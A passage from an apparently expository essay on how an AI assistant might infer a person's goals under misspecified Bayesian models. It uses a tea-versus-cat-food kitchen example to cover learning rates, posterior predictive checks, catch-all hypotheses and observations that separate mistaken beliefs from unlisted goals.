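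Suppose the person feeding the cat handles its food in 60% of her actions and divides the rest equally among the other three kinds. If tea and coffee also divide their remaining probability equally, the divergence is 0.75 for tea and 1.14 for coffee. The log odds of tea over coffee then rise by an average of 0.39 per action. After 20 typical actions, the odds are about 2,700 to 1 and the posterior for tea is 99.96%. A random chooser has a divergence of only 0.27, so the posterior would settle on it if it were on the list.

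Berk's theorem concerns closeness in predictions, which may have little to do with closeness in what the person wants. For example, the goals of feeding the cat and poisoning the cat may lead to very similar predictions. If two wrong goals predict the person's behavior equally well, the log odds between them drift randomly, so the assistant may at times be nearly certain of one and later of the other.

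Standard updating can do even worse when a model has many possible structures. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) show this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. In their simulations, a coin toss determined whether each data point was noisy or lay exactly at zero, but the model assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. A simple model predicted best of all the candidates, but as the data grew, the posterior moved towards more complicated and less accurate ones. This can happen because an average of many bad models may predict better than any single one, and the posterior gives them weight for how well they predict together.

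Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, called the learning rate, so that each observation counts for less. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses the learning rate by testing how well models drawn from the posterior predict the next data point. In the two-goal kitchen, a learning rate of 0.2 would reduce the posterior for tea after five actions from 97% to 67%. But any fixed rate above zero only delays the wrong conclusion, because the odds for tea still grow with every action.

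The simulations concern regression, but they suggest a risk for systems that can always add another goal. If such a system assumes that a person is always equally careful, it may add goals to explain changes in how careful the person is. Further data may then increase its confidence in these spurious goals.

### Checking fit in absolute terms

An assistant has to compare its predictions with the data to find out whether all the listed goals fit badly. A posterior predictive check does this by simulating new data from the fitted model and calculating how often the simulated data are at least as extreme as the real data. It is a standard way to do the kind of model criticism that *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* recommends.

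In the kitchen, the assistant could count how often the person handles cat food. After one such action, the posterior is 67% tea and 33% coffee, and the model would produce a count that high 8.3% of the time. This falls to 0.85% after two actions and 0.09% after three. With a threshold of 1%, the assistant would notice the misfit after the second action, when its posterior for tea is 80%.

The result depends on what someone chooses to count, and a check on how long the person spends in the kitchen might have found nothing unusual. The check is also slightly lenient because it uses the same actions to fit the model and to test it. Before the assistant updated on those actions, the probability of two cat-food actions in a row was 0.63%. The check would also raise false alarms. If a person makes tea three times a day and handles cat food by accident as often as the model predicts, her first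 two actions will both involve cat food about once a month.

A better model of mistakes makes the check less sensitive to missing goals. Suppose the assistant allows a 2% chance that the person has mistaken the tin for the tea caddy. After five actions, the assistant is almost certain that she has, and its model now produces that many cat-food actions about 8% of the time, so the check finds no problem. If she wants to feed the cat, the assistant will take the tin away and hand her the tea.

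A catch-all hypothesis reserves probability for alternatives that have not been named in advance. Giving it a flat likelihood meets Barnard's objection, because the likelihood is then definite. Wenmackers and Romeijn leave the likelihood indefinite, so the ratios between the listed goals' probabilities stay exact, but the probabilities themselves become ranges.

If the catch-all has a prior of 1% and can give the actions any probability, the posterior for tea lies between 59% and 67% after one cat-food action, between 31% and 80% after two, and between 0.05% and 97% after five. The assistant can still say that tea is 32 times as probable as coffee, but not whether tea is probable. This accurately describes what it knows but gives it little help in deciding whether to boil the kettle.

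The range also widens when a listed goal is correct. If cat-feeding were the only listed goal, a catch-all with a 1% prior could receive up to 99.6% of the posterior after twenty cat-feeding actions, because some distribution in the set predicts exactly those twenty actions. To help decide when to look for new goals, the catch-all must exclude distributions that fit the data only in hindsight. Flat slots do this, but they lose the openness that Wenmackers and Romeijn wanted to preserve.

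### Observations that separate the explanations

An assistant can learn more by changing what the person knows. With the two tins, it could tell her that the left one holds cat food. She should then take the right tin with a probability of 80% if she wants tea and 20% if she wants to feed the cat. Suppose a false belief was twice as probable as a missing goal before the assistant told her. If she switches to the right tin, the false belief becomes eight times as probable as the missing goal. If she still takes the left tin, the missing goal becomes twice as probable as the false belief, and if she takes it a second time, eight times as probable.

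This can work even when the assistant has never considered the cat. Someone who wants tea and knows what the tins hold has only a 0.8% chance of choosing the cat food three times in a row. After seeing three such choices, the assistant would have a reason to look for a new goal, with one of the main alternatives largely ruled out.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example about poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only with four tens. She calls his bet. She may want the money and think four tens unlikely, or she may infer from Bob's confidence that he has them and want to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand, her two possible reward functions are exact opposites. The researchers note that, in practice, one could tell which one she has by watching her when she knows Bob's cards. If she knows his hand is weaker, she should call if she wants the money and fold if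 she wants to flatter him. They add that this judgement, too, relies on many assumptions about people.

Other changes to the situation can help to separate slips and poor planning:

| Observation | Unlisted goal | False belief | Slip | Poor planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She learns what the tin holds | She continues | She changes tins | She was already going to | Little change |
| The same situation arises another day | She probably does it again | She does it again if nobody has corrected her | She rarely does it again | She may do it again |
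| The assistant offers to undo the action | She refuses | She accepts once she knows the facts | She accepts | She accepts once she sees the problem |
| The tea is now within easy reach | She still takes the cat food | She still takes the wrong tin | Little change | She takes the tea |

These expectations rest on ordinary assumptions about people, and some cells would change with the person. Someone may refuse an offer to undo a slip because she is embarrassed, or repeat the slip because she is tired every morning. The participants in the maze and Block Words experiments could only watch, so they couldn't try any of this.

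Giving people information can also change what they want. A woman who picked up the tin by mistake may hear the words "cat food", remember that the cat hasn't eaten, and decide to feed it. The assistant would see her continue after learning the facts and conclude that she had meant to feed the cat from the start.
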